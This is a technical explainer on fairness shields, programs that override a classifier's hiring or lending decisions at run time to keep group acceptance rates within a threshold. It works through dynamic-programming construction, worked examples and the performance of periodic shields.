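# Shields that override a classifier's accept or reject decisions at run time

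## The problem a shield addresses and where the idea came from

A shield is a small program with explicit rules that stands between a classifier and the people or systems its decisions affect. The classifier, a model learned from data, recommends accepting or rejecting each case. The shield reads that recommendation and makes the final decision by confirming or reversing it. Engineers first developed shields to stop hardware, and later learning software, from breaking safety rules. Since 2024 a few computer scientists have also used them to keep a sequence of decisions fair between groups of people.

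*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company hiring a customer service team in a country with two official languages. A model screens the applications, and the company answers each candidate before seeing the next. If the model's recommendations go out unchanged, the balance between the two language groups depends entirely on the model and on who happens to apply. A shield placed after the model can track that balance and, when it is at risk, accept a candidate the model would have rejected or reject one the model would have accepted. Each such reversal is an intervention. Language is the protected attribute here, meaning the characteristic that defines the groups. In lending or criminal justice, the protected attribute is more often sex, race or age.

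### Three measures of fairness

Whether the balance is in danger depends on what the company means by balance. Demographic parity looks only at acceptance. For a model, it requires that a randomly drawn applicant from either group have the same chance of success: P(accept | A) = P(accept | B). For a run, meaning one actual sequence of cases, recommendations and final decisions, counts replace the probabilities. The gap is the difference between two acceptance rates:

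|(accepted from A ÷ applicants from A) − (accepted from B ÷ applicants from B)|

Requiring exactly equal acceptance rates is too strict. With 50 applicants in one group and 49 in the other, the rates are equal only if everybody or nobody is accepted. So a specification sets a bias threshold, κ, and a run counts as fair if the gap between the rates is no larger than κ.

Disparate impact is the ratio of the same two acceptance rates, so equal rates give 1. For a model the ratio is P(accept | A) ÷ P(accept | B), and for a run it is the ratio of the observed rates. Whether we subtract or divide matters most when few people are accepted. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, which almost any threshold on the difference would allow, even though one group is accepted at twice the rate of the other.

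Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates only among qualified people. For a model, it requires P(accept | qualified, A) = P(accept | qualified, B). For a run, the counts include only applicants who were qualified, so someone has to find out who they were. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that an employer can typically judge this only after the person has worked in the team for some time.

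The same decisions can satisfy one of these measures and violate another. Suppose 50 people apply from each group, 30 of the A speakers and 20 of the B speakers are qualified, and the company hires exactly the qualified ones. Equal opportunity holds perfectly, but the demographic parity gap is 0.2 and the disparate impact ratio is 1.5. A rule about the make-up of the team is a separate requirement. If 80 of 100 applicants speak A and the company accepts half of each group, demographic parity holds and the team has 40 speakers of A and 10 of B.

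### A fair model can produce an unfair run

Over short runs, judging fairness by counts instead of probabilities can change whether a model passes. Suppose a model accepts applicants from either group with probability 0.5. The model may apply a fixed rule, in which case the randomness comes from who applies. Its acceptance probabilities satisfy demographic parity exactly. Now suppose 50 people from each group apply, independently of one another, and κ is 0.1.

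Call the number accepted from group A X and the number accepted from group B Y. The gap exceeds 0.1 when |X − Y| ÷ 50 is greater than 0.1, which means that X and Y differ by at least 6. To find how often this happens, add the acceptances in group A to the rejections in group B, which gives X + (50 − Y). Since acceptance and rejection are equally likely, this total behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and its distance from 50 is exactly the difference between X and Y. The gap is therefore too large whenever 100 tosses produce 56 or more heads, or 44 or fewer. With C(100, k) for the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 100,

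P(56 or more heads) = [C(100, 56) + C(100, 57) + … + C(100, 100)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.136

The other tail is equally likely, so in total a model with no bias breaks the threshold in about 27% of runs.

The figure depends heavily on the length of the run. The same model exceeds the threshold about half the time with 10 people per group, but only about once in 700 runs with 500 per group. Conversely, a model that accepts one group with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4 is biased by the same standard, but it stays within the threshold in about 18% of runs with 50 people per group.

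In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) use a sequence of coin tosses to distinguish two questions. Whether heads and tails came up equally often is a different question from whether the coins were fair, and answering one does not answer the other.

Cano Córdoba argues that a large gap between two groups' hiring rates after many decisions is a harm in its own right, even if the rates would eventually converge. That seems right for anyone who has to live with the result, even if the model gave both groups the same chance, because people who applied this year gain nothing if the rates even out over the next ten. The argument is much weaker for very short runs, where a strict threshold mostly reacts to chance. If one of three candidates from one group is hired and two of three from the other, the rates already differ by a third, but Cano Córdoba accepts that it would be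 unreasonable to read anything into that gap. If the rates are still one third and two thirds after 1,000 candidates, the gap is good evidence of a biased process.

### Where to act and when to check

A developer who wants smaller gaps can change the data before training, by reweighting examples or adjusting labels. They can also change the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment, or adjust the trained model's outputs by a rule fixed once before deployment, such as a separate cut-off score for each group. All of these methods settle the decision rule before the first applicant arrives. They can make the model's probabilities fair, but the 27% calculation started from probabilities that were already fair. The remaining option is to act on each decision as it comes, using the record of earlier decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) classes shields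 with the methods that adjust outputs, but distinguishes them by timing. According to the paper, the other methods modify the decision-maker once, before deployment, while a shield works during deployment.

Acting on the record of past decisions requires choosing when that record must be fair. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows why the end of the process may be too late. In its example, two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B gets the same in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, so a check at the end would show no difference between them. A check after two months would show that, under the first plan, country A has received 40,000 doses and country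 B none, which matters a great deal if early vaccination prevents illness.

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish several schedules for checking fairness. Long-term fairness is checked once, at the end of the process. Periodic fairness is checked at regular intervals, such as every month or quarter, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness is checked when a specified event occurs in the process, such as the delivery of each further million doses. The similar term "bounded-horizon fairness", used in the fairness-shield literature, means a check after a set number of decisions, called the horizon. Cano and colleagues defend fixed horizons and periodic checks as practical because regulators usually assess fairness after a limited time or at yearly or quarterly intervals.

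If fairness is required only over a single horizon, an algorithm could behave fairly up to the last decision that counts and then discriminate freely, as Cano Córdoba notes. Regular reviews of the whole record prevent much of this, though the record may still cross the threshold between what Cano Córdoba calls "examination dates".

All these checks need memory, because nobody can judge the next shipment or hire without knowing who received the earlier ones. The memory can be small. In a simulated bank that lent to two groups, the most successful learning agent that Alamdari and colleagues tested stored only how many more loans one group had received than the other. The agent also trained on hypothetical variants of its own experience, so its success was not due to the compact memory alone. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving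 older decisions less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the process runs.

Alamdari and colleagues score a decision policy by its average fairness over the runs it might produce. That average can be good even when many individual runs are unfair, as in the hiring calculation. Cano and colleagues wanted to guarantee fairness on every run, so they drew on a long tradition in computer security and hardware design that deals with individual runs.

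### From security monitors to shields

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system security kernels are examples. A typical rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce a rule only if each execution can be judged by itself and every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing can undo it. They cannot enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done in other executions.

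Schneider was writing about security, but the requirement that each execution be judged on its own also separates the two versions of demographic parity. Equal acceptance probabilities are a property of all the runs a model might produce, so no monitor can verify them by observing one run. Whether acceptance rates are equal to within κ can be determined from a single run, so a program that monitors the run as it happens may be able to enforce this version.

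Halting the program is a poor remedy in hiring, however, because a company that stops recruiting cannot build a team. Schneider mentioned in passing that a monitor could instead replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003; journal version 2005) developed a theory of such editing. An edit automaton is an abstract machine that can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. The paper also set out two conditions for good enforcement. Soundness means that everything the outside world observes obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any execution that already obeyed the rule. Without the transparency condition, enforcement would be trivial, because a monitor could ignore the program and always produce the same harmless output.

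One of their examples resembles fairness at a horizon. A program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. After eight steps without a release, the program does not yet comply, but it can still do so by releasing the resource on the ninth. Similarly, if the gap in a hiring record is too large halfway through the year, it can still be narrowed before the year ends.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield for hardware that must produce an output at every tick of a clock. Such a system cannot halt, and a monitor cannot delay its outputs to see what happens next, so the shield has to correct a wrong output immediately. In the paper's example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield changes at least one of them to red. If an emergency vehicle approaches,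 the shield makes sure that both are red. Keeping both lights red forever would be safe but useless, so the paper also requires minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and as little as possible.

Their method builds the shield automatically from the rules, without examining the controller's design. This made it attractive for components bought from other firms, whose source code the buyer never sees, and it suits a classifier whose inner workings are just as hard to inspect. An engineer can check the small shield instead of the large system behind it.

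Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a shield around software that learns by trial and error. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action with a safe one afterward. Both approaches provide protection during training as well as in later use. Alshiekh and colleagues also stressed that the shield must plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must avoid every state from which disaster is unavoidable, and for that it needs at least a rough model of how its surroundings behave. Research on these shields continues with *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns shields that learn such a model as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for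 each action.

A fairness violation can also become unavoidable before the run ends. Suppose 45 people from each language group have applied, and the company has accepted 30 from A and 15 from B. Five more from each group are still to come. Even if a shield rejects all five remaining speakers of A and accepts all five of B, the final acceptance rates will be 30 out of 50 and 20 out of 50, a gap of 0.2. The shield can no longer bring the gap within a κ of 0.1, so it should have stepped in earlier.

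The fairness shield of Cano and colleagues sits after the classifier and adapts the older idea to this problem. Its requirement applies to a set of counts over the whole run, so no single acceptance or rejection is forbidden in the way that two green lights are. Each reversal has an intervention cost, and because the shield can often choose which decisions to reverse, it looks for the lowest expected total. *Energy Shields for Fairness*, which appeared in May 2026, identified only one earlier work that enforced fairness at run time.

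## What the shield sees and how it takes the final decision

That earlier work was the fairness shield of Cano and colleagues. They argue for putting a separate program after the classifier mainly because it can give a guarantee. A fairness shield keeps the gap within the threshold at the horizon on every possible run, including those where even an unbiased model would exceed the threshold by chance.

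Like the earlier hardware shields, the fairness shield treats the classifier as a black box, so Cano and colleagues present shields as a trusted third party. A company that rents its screening model from a vendor could have someone else build the shield, and a regulator could examine the shield without seeing the vendor's code. The method also comes with a proof that its shields satisfy the fairness rule.

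How much the company still has to trust the vendor depends on what passes from the classifier to the shield.

### What goes in and what comes out

For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the intervention cost, a positive number that the shield incurs if its final decision differs from the recommendation. The shield also has the record of all earlier inputs and final decisions in the run. Mathematically, a shield is a function that takes this record and the current input and returns either accept or reject.

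In the hiring example, the classifier uses the whole application, including language, years of experience and education. The shield receives only the language and the classifier's two outputs, a recommendation and a cost. It therefore cannot distinguish two speakers of language A with the same recommendation and cost, even if one has ten years of experience and the other has none. Cano and colleagues leave out the other features because the classifier has already condensed them into the cost. This keeps the shield small, but the shield cannot correct a classifier that misjudges experience or education.

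The simplest choice is to assign every intervention the same cost, so that the total is the number of interventions. Cano and colleagues did this in their experiments. The alternative is to base the cost on the classifier's confidence, so that reversing the decision on a clearly strong or clearly weak candidate has a higher cost than reversing a borderline one. In a later version of the experiments, Cano Córdoba took the cost from the last layer of the neural network, which assigns each possible label a value between 0 and 1, and found that the total cost closely tracked the accuracy lost.

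If the classifier supplies its own costs, a vendor could overstate them for decisions it wants to protect. This would change which decisions the shield overrides, but it would not make the run unfair, because the fairness rule ignores cost. A false entry for an applicant's group would do more damage, because the shield would then balance the wrong numbers.

For equal opportunity, somebody also has to report after each decision whether the applicant was in fact qualified, and the shield adds this true label to its record. Because the decision comes before the label, whoever builds the shield also needs the probability that an applicant with a given group, recommendation and cost is qualified. The design keeps track of only one decision whose label is still missing, so it assumes that each label arrives before the next decision. This assumption is met in tests on historical data with known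 labels, but not in hiring, where the label comes late for the people hired and may never come for the others.

In some organisations, a human expert makes the final decision and the classifier only advises. For these cases, Cano and colleagues suggest using the shield to adjust the advice before the expert reads it. The guarantee then covers only the advice, which the expert is free to ignore.

### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

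Cano Córdoba names and formally defines the two arrangements that Alshiekh and colleagues used. A pre-shield lists the permitted actions in advance, and a post-shield confirms or replaces the choice afterward. The fairness shield is a post-shield.

A post-shield makes sense when there are only two possible decisions. A pre-shield for a self-driving car can remove the dangerous combinations of braking and acceleration and still leave many others to choose from, but a pre-shield for hiring can only allow both decisions or force one. It would also have to act before the classifier made a recommendation, without information on whether the candidate was outstanding or borderline. A post-shield can use that information to decide which recommendations to reverse.

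Cano Córdoba also asks what it means for a shield to interfere as little as possible. Under one definition, a shield is minimal if it steps in only where every other shield that enforces the rule would step in too. Some rules have no minimal shield. Suppose the company must accept at least one applicant at some point, with no deadline. A shield that enforces this rule has to overrule the classifier after some number of rejections in a row, say 50. But a classifier that was about to reject one more person and accept the next would have complied without help. A deadline removes the problem, because the shield can then wait for the last applicant who could still satisfy the rule. In a fairness specification, the horizon is such a deadline.

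But this definition treats all interventions as equally bad, so reversing a borderline decision counts the same as reversing a confident one. The fairness shield therefore minimizes expected total cost instead.

### Working backward from the horizon

Fairness at the horizon is a hard constraint, so the method searches only among shields that keep every possible run within the bias threshold κ after T decisions, and it selects the one with the lowest expected cost. Cano and colleagues call the result a FinHzn shield, short for finite horizon.

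To calculate an expected cost, the method needs the probability θ(x) that the next input will be x, where x consists of a group, a recommendation and a cost c. The designer may know these probabilities or estimate them by querying the classifier. Poor estimates raise the shield's cost but don't break the guarantee, provided they give a nonzero probability to every input that can occur.

Let v(h) be the lowest expected cost from now until the horizon, given the record h. The calculation starts at the end. If h already contains all T decisions, there is nothing left to pay for, and all that matters is whether the run is fair:

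v(h) = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and v(h) = ∞ otherwise.

For a shorter record, the shield can confirm the next recommendation at no charge or reverse it for c. Either way the record grows by one decision, and the value of the longer record is already available from the previous step of the calculation:

v(h) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(h, confirm x), c + v(h, reverse x) }

The sum is over all possible inputs x. This technique is called dynamic programming, and it solves a long problem by starting from its last step.

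The infinite cost enforces the constraint. If confirming a recommendation would make an unfair ending unavoidable, that option has infinite value and the minimum falls on the other one. If any possible applicant, however unlikely, would leave the shield with two infinite options, the whole sum is infinite. A finite value therefore means that the shield can guarantee fairness from this point on, whoever applies.

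Once the values are in place, the decision itself is a simple comparison. The shield reverses a recommendation if

c < v(h, confirm x) − v(h, reverse x),

that is, if the reversal costs less now than it should save later. The formula for the decision that Cano and colleagues print in the main text leaves out the immediate cost c, although their proof includes it.

### An example with two applicants

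The smallest interesting case has a horizon of two. Each applicant speaks A or B with equal probability. The classifier accepts speakers of A with probability 0.9 and speakers of B with probability 0.2. Overriding its decision costs 0.2 for a speaker of A and 1 for a speaker of B.

The fairness rule is demographic parity with any threshold below 1. If the two applicants come from different groups, each group's acceptance rate is either 0 or 1, so both applicants must get the same outcome. If they come from the same group, there is no second rate to compare, so Cano and colleagues set the gap between rates to zero, and the rule doesn't restrict either decision.

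The two applicants in a pair come from different groups half the time. Without a shield, the classifier then treats them differently with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so 37% of all pairs violate the rule.

To find the best shield, start with the second applicant. Suppose the shield has accepted a speaker of A. If the next applicant also speaks A, no intervention is necessary. If the next applicant speaks B, which happens half the time, the shield must accept, and with probability 0.8 this means overruling the classifier at a cost of 1. The expected cost is ½ × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The same reasoning gives the other three values:

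- after rejecting a speaker of A, ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1
- after accepting a speaker of B, ½ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01
- after rejecting a speaker of B, ½ × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

For the first applicant, the shield compares confirming with reversing:

| First applicant and recommendation | Probability | Expected cost of confirming | Expected cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accept | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
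| A, reject | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 + 0.40 = 0.60 |
| B, accept | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 |
| B, reject | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 |

Reversing the recommendation has a lower cost than confirming it only in the first row. The optimal shield therefore rejects a first applicant who speaks A even though the classifier recommended accepting that person and no gap exists yet. Its expected cost is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.177. A shield that always confirms the first recommendation and corrects the second when necessary has an expected cost of 0.222, because the 0.30 in the first term becomes 0.40.

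The early rejection reduces the risk of a costlier intervention later. After accepting a speaker of A, the shield runs a 40% risk of having to accept a speaker of B against the classifier's advice, at a cost of 1. The early rejection costs 0.2 and reduces that risk to 10%. In 60% of the cases in which the shield makes this rejection, the run would have been fair without any intervention, because the second applicant either also speaks A or is a speaker of B whom the classifier would have accepted.

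The optimal shield has the lowest cost, but it intervenes more often than the shield that waits, with an average of 0.685 interventions per pair compared with 0.37. It also accepts only 0.425 applicants per pair on average, compared with 1.1 for both the waiting shield and the classifier without a shield, because it achieves equality mainly by rejecting speakers of A. The calculation assigns no value to filling the team, so a company that cares about that has to include it in the costs or add a separate rule.

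The early rejection lowers the expected cost only if overriding a decision on a speaker of A costs less than 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If every intervention costs 1, the best shield waits for the second applicant. The comparison must also include the immediate cost. A shield that followed the printed formula would accept every first applicant who speaks B, because that leaves the lowest cost for later, and it would incur a cost of 1 each time the classifier disagreed. If it confirmed the classifier's recommendation whenever the formula gave a tie, its expected cost would be 0.545, three times the optimum.

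Part of the expected cost arises because the shield must decide on the first applicant before the second appears. If it could see both applications before deciding, it could repair every unfair pair by changing the outcome for the speaker of A, at an expected cost of 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.074. Deciding in sequence adds 0.103 to that.

The waiting shield is minimal by Cano Córdoba's definition because it intervenes only when confirming the classifier's decision would make the violation certain. *Energy Shields for Fairness* describes a similar "naive shield" for a rule that must hold after every decision. If the share of acceptances must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and stands at 40 out of 100, another rejection would take it below 0.4, to 40 out of 101, so the naive shield turns the rejection into an acceptance. The paper criticises deterministic shields for switching abruptly between doing nothing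 and taking full control. A fixed-horizon shield can soften this by planning ahead and spreading its interventions over the run, but it still intervenes in each decision either with certainty or not at all.

### Near the end of a longer run

Cano Córdoba gives an example of the same trade-off with a horizon of 50 and a threshold of 0.2. After 48 candidates, 24 from each group, the company has accepted 12 speakers of A and 17 of B. The gap is 5/24, or about 0.208, which is slightly above the threshold, but the rule applies only at the horizon. The 49th candidate speaks B, and the classifier recommends accepting.

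If the shield confirms the recommendation to accept the 49th candidate, group B's acceptance rate becomes 18 out of 25. The shield must then accept the last candidate if they are a speaker of A and reject them if they are a speaker of B, whatever the classifier recommends. If the shield rejects the 49th candidate instead, the rate becomes 17 out of 25, and the gap will stay within 0.2 whatever the last decision is.

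Suppose both languages and both recommendations are equally likely for the last candidate, and the average intervention cost is 0.5. Cano Córdoba built the shields for the thesis experiments on similar assumptions. If the shield confirms the classifier's recommendation to accept the 49th candidate, it will have to intervene when the last candidate is a speaker of A with a recommendation to reject or a speaker of B with a recommendation to accept. This happens in half of all cases, so the expected later cost is 0.25. The shield rejects the 49th candidate only if the cost of overriding the classifier is below 0.25, which is true for a borderline candidate but not for a strong one.

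A recruiter without a shield might follow the model until balance was almost impossible to achieve, then correct everything at once. Cano Córdoba argues that this could mean turning away many qualified speakers of A late in the process and searching longer for suitable speakers of B. The recursion avoids these late corrections whenever correcting earlier has a lower expected cost.

### From histories to counters

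Working through every possible record is feasible for two applicants but not for 100. Even with a constant cost, each applicant has one of four combinations of group and recommendation, and the shield can accept or reject. That makes eight possibilities per applicant and 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible records for 100 applicants.

Demographic parity, however, depends on only four counts: the number of applicants from each group and the number accepted from each. The order of arrival, the classifier's past recommendations and the costs already incurred do not affect it. Two records with the same counts are equivalent from then on, so the method needs only one value for both.

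The number of different counts is easy to work out. Every applicant ends up in one of four boxes: A accepted, A rejected, B accepted or B rejected. The number of ways to distribute at most 100 applicants among four boxes is

C(104, 4) = (104 × 103 × 102 × 101) ÷ 24 = 4,598,126.

Cano and colleagues report that building a shield for demographic parity at this horizon, which has 4.6 million states, took about one second and 30 MB of memory. They prove that time and memory grow at most in proportion to the number of counter states times the number of possible inputs. With four counters, this bound grows roughly as the fourth power of the horizon.

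The number of states grows with the fourth power of the horizon, which is much slower than exponential growth but still limits the exact method. A horizon of 200 decisions has about 70 million states, and a horizon of 1,000 has about 42 billion. At four bytes per state, the values for 1,000 decisions would take up 168 GB, five times the memory of the workstation used in the experiments. The method is therefore best suited to runs of a few hundred decisions at most. Chance also does the most harm in these shorter runs, although a biased model would still need correcting over longer ones.

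Equal opportunity is harder to compute. Its four basic counts include only qualified applicants, so they do not determine how many decisions remain. The shield needs a fifth counter for unqualified applicants and a sixth to hold the latest decision until its true label arrives. With a horizon of only 75, the calculation took 1.5 seconds and used 1.3 GB of memory.

The recursion also assumes that earlier decisions do not affect who applies later. In lending, for example, a group that the bank keeps rejecting might stop applying. Cano and colleagues note that the probabilities θ(x) could be made to depend on the record. The saving from counters would remain only if the probabilities depended on the record solely through the existing counts, or through those and a few extra counts.

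### When everyone has to get the same answer

A fair shield always exists for demographic parity and equal opportunity. A shield that accepts everybody gives both groups an acceptance rate of 1, and one that rejects everybody gives both a rate of 0. In either case the gap is zero, whatever the threshold, the horizon or the order of arrival. The search for an optimal fair shield therefore always has a solution.

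The drawback is that a strict enough threshold can force the shield to treat all applicants alike. Cano and colleagues consider a threshold below 1/T and a run in which the first T − 1 applicants all come from group A. If the shield has accepted some and rejected others, group A's acceptance rate is at least 1/(T − 1) away from both 0 and 1. If the last applicant then comes from group B, that single decision sets group B's rate to 0 or 1, and either value differs from group A's rate by more than the threshold. To be safe, the shield must have treated all the earlier applicants alike.

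Cano and colleagues add that such lopsided orders are rare in most applications. With a threshold below 1/T, though, the mere possibility of one prevents the shield from changing its answer. Suppose the shield has accepted everyone so far, including at least one speaker of B, and the next applicant speaks A. If the shield rejected this applicant and everyone after that also spoke A, group B's acceptance rate would stay at 1, while group A would have at least one rejection among fewer than T people, and the gap would exceed the threshold. Because the guarantee must hold in this case too, the shield cannot reject the applicant. Everyone gets the same answer as the first applicant, even if the two groups alternate perfectly. Only the final applicant in a run where all T people come from the same group can get a different one.

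With 100 decisions, this happens only for thresholds below 0.01. Cano and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, where the constraint is looser but still applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and no speaker of B has applied yet. If the shield had accepted ten speakers of A and rejected ten, the next 79 applicants might all speak A and the last one B. Group A's acceptance rate would then be between 10/99 and 89/99, while group B's would be 0 or 1, so the two rates would differ by more than 0.1. To rule this out, the shield has to accept the next speaker of A after ten acceptances and nine rejections, however weak the candidate.

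How often this comes up depends on the size of the smaller group. If both groups are equally common, the first 19 applicants all come from the same group about once in 260,000 runs. In the bank marketing data that Cano and colleagues used, the smaller age group makes up 2.6% of the people. If applicants arrived at random from that population, the first 19 would all belong to the larger group in about 61% of runs. In those runs, a classifier that accepted about half of the 19 would be close to the point where the shield has to take over.

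## Keeping decisions fair at every review and in the long run

A fixed-horizon shield guarantees fairness only once, but a company that hires all year has to account for its decisions repeatedly. Cano and colleagues therefore require the gap, counted from the first decision, to be at most κ at every review, which takes place after T decisions, 2T, 3T and so on.

The simplest approach is to restart the same shield after each review. Each period is then fair by itself, but the decisions from all periods taken together may not be.

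### How fair periods add up to an unfair record

Suppose one speaker of A and 99 speakers of B apply in the first period, and the company rejects them all. In the second, 99 speakers of A and one speaker of B apply, and the company accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period. But over the two periods together, the company has accepted 99 of 100 speakers of A and 1 of 100 speakers of B, a gap of 0.98.

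Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To see what drives it, suppose the company treats both groups alike within each period, accepting a share r₁ of all applicants in the first and r₂ in the second. Let a be the fraction of all A speakers who applied in the first period, and b the same fraction for B. Group A's overall acceptance rate is then a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂, group B's is b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, and the difference simplifies to

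gap = |a − b| × |r₁ − r₂|

A large gap therefore arises only if the groups apply at different times and the company accepts a much larger share of applicants at one time than at the other. In the extreme case, the formula gives 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. If 40 speakers of A and 60 of B apply when the company accepts 30%, and 60 speakers of A and 40 of B apply when it accepts 50%, the gap is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

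The problem can also arise when the company accepts some people and rejects others in each period. In a milder example from the same paper, with numbers added here, the company first accepts 1 of 10 speakers of A and 1 of 90 speakers of B. In the next period it accepts 89 of 90 speakers of A and 9 of 10 speakers of B. The gap in acceptance rates is about 0.09 in each period, within a threshold of 0.1, but over both periods the company accepts 90% of the speakers of A and 10% of the speakers of B.

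### Reusing one shield

Cano and colleagues propose three periodic shields. All three work for demographic parity and equal opportunity, which are differences between two rates, but not for disparate impact, which is a ratio of two rates.

The simplest, Static-Fair, computes one fixed-horizon shield for T decisions and restarts it in every period, with no memory of earlier periods. Cano and colleagues prove that the whole record stays fair if the two groups have the same number of applicants in every period (or, for equal opportunity, the same number of qualified applicants). In the thesis version, Cano Córdoba requires only that each group's share of the applicants stay constant from period to period. This is enough because each group's overall rate is then the unweighted average of its rates in the individual periods, so the overall gap cannot exceed the largest gap in any one period.

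Even a tiny departure from equal numbers can break the guarantee. Suppose κ is 0.1 and each period has nine applicants. The company first accepts 3 of 5 speakers of A and 2 of 4 speakers of B, then 2 of 4 speakers of A and 2 of 5 speakers of B. The gap in acceptance rates is exactly 0.1 in each period, but over both periods the rates are 5/9 and 4/9, a gap of about 0.111, which exceeds κ. When the condition fails, Static-Fair continues unchanged and keeps each period fair, but it no longer guarantees a limit on the gap across all periods combined.

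Static-BW uses a stricter rule that does keep decisions fair when periods are combined. BW stands for "bounded welfare", where welfare means a group's acceptance rate. The designer chooses a lower limit l and an upper limit u, no more than κ apart, and the shield keeps both groups' acceptance rates within these limits in every period. A group's overall rate lies between its lowest and highest period rates, so both overall rates also stay within the limits and differ by at most κ.

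A small group may have no possible acceptance rate inside the band. With limits of l = 0.4 and u = 0.5, a group of three can only have a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The guarantee therefore requires each group to have at least 1/(u − l) applicants in every period, rounded up, which is ten in this case. This is enough because the shield can accept 0.4n of a group's n applicants, rounded up. That number is less than 0.4n + 1, which is at most 0.5n when n is at least 10.

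Static-BW has no fairness requirement for a period in which a group turns out to be too small. By Cano and colleagues' formula, however, the shield becomes inactive only once the group can no longer reach the minimum size. Until then, it has to keep both rates where they could still end up inside the band, so it may reverse several decisions before it becomes inactive. This conflicts with their description of the shield as never intervening in periods when a group is too small.

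The band also restricts how many people the company accepts overall. A classifier that normally accepts 30% of applicants would need correcting in every period under limits of 0.4 and 0.5, even if it treated the two groups identically.

### Recomputing the shield at each review

For the third shield, Dynamic, a program computes a new fixed-horizon shield at the start of each period. It uses the same backward recursion but measures fairness at the end of the period over the whole record instead of just the latest period. If earlier periods left group B behind, the new shield has to make up enough of the difference by the next review.

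Sometimes no shield can guarantee this. Suppose κ is 0.05 and the first 100 applicants included two speakers of A and 98 speakers of B. The company accepted one speaker of A and 49 speakers of B, so the gap is zero. Now suppose the next 99 applicants all speak B. If the last applicant before the next review also speaks B, group A's rate stays at 1/2, and B's must be within 0.05 of that. If the last applicant speaks A, group A's rate becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and B's must be within 0.05 of one of those. The shield has to settle B's rate before the last applicant's group is known, and no rate works in both cases.

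Cano and colleagues print this example with a threshold of 0.1, but the shield can stay within that threshold by bringing B's rate to about 0.42, which is within 0.1 of both 1/2 and 1/3.

The Dynamic shield's guarantee depends on the number of people from each group on the whole record at the end of the next period, n_A and n_B. However that period turns out, they must satisfy

1/n_A + 1/n_B ≤ κ + current gap

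The left side measures how far rounding can move the gap. In the proof, the shield keeps each group close to its current rate, rounding acceptances down for the group with the higher rate and up for the other. This changes the gap by at most the effect of one person's decision in each group. A larger current gap leaves more room for that change, so the condition is easier to meet.

Suppose 25 people from each group have applied, the gap is zero and another 50 people will apply. In the worst case, all 50 belong to one group. The left side of the condition is then 1/25 + 1/75, or about 0.053, which is within a threshold of 0.1. Because the counts only grow, the condition generally becomes easier to meet over time.

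When the condition fails, Dynamic drops the fairness requirement for the next period and doesn't intervene. The theorem requires the condition to hold at every review, so a single failure voids the guarantee. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee for two groups as probabilistic, with a failure rate that depends on who applies.

### How the periodic shields performed

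Cano and colleagues tested the three shields on classifiers trained only for accuracy. They used four standard datasets: census records for predicting income, COMPAS records for predicting reoffending, German loan applications and a bank's marketing campaign. They ran 20 simulations, each with 10 periods of 50 decisions.

| Measure | Shield | Condition held | Fairness held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% |
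| Demographic parity | Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Demographic parity | Dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-Fair | 0% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-BW | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Equal opportunity | Dynamic | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well even though its condition never held. A likely reason is that the acceptance rate changed little between periods, since the same classifier judged people from the same data throughout. By the product formula, differences in who applied in each period would then have had little effect. A company that hires freely in spring and hardly at all in autumn could not count on the same result, especially if the two groups tend to apply at different times of year.

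Static-BW's poor results come from small groups. In the German loan data, the smaller age group makes up 19% of the people. With a threshold of 0.1, the condition requires at least ten members of this group among 50 applicants, which happens in about 48% of random samples. The chance of this happening ten periods in a row is about 1 in 1,400.

The 100% in the first Dynamic row is harder to explain. With a threshold of 0.1, the printed condition requires at least six people from the smaller group in the first period, even if the current gap is as large as the threshold allows. The minority in the bank data is so small that a random sample of 50 contains that many only about once in 550 tries. The reported figure may therefore reflect a weaker condition, such as whether the program found a working shield. The fairness results don't depend on this, but they come from simulations and don't guarantee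 fairness for populations like the bank's.

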